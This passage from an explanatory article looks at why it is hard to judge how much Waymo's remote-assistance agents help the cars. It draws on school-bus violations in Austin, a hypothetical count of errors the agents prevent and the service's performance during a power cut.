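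Comparing the cars with human drivers doesn't show what the agents contributed either. Waymo believes it performs better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the school district reportedly reduced the number. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit such violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Both claims concern the car and its remote assistance together, so either could be true whether the agents performed well or poorly.

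Incident reports also leave out what would have happened without an agent. Suppose cars ask agents about 1,000 school buses that are signalling, and would illegally pass 100 of them if they decided alone. If agents answer 990 of the questions correctly and the cars follow every answer, ten cars pass a bus illegally, and all ten incidents involve an agent's mistake. The agents prevented a net 90 violations, but these leave no record outside the company because a car that waits for a school bus is not an incident.

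How well the service worked during the power cut also depends on how many confirmations agents answered in total. If they answered thousands within seconds and a few hundred late, the service worked well until the last part of the afternoon. If they answered only a few hundred in total, it was failing for most of the cars that depended on it. The 7,000 successful crossings don't settle the question, because Waymo has not said how many of them involved an agent.
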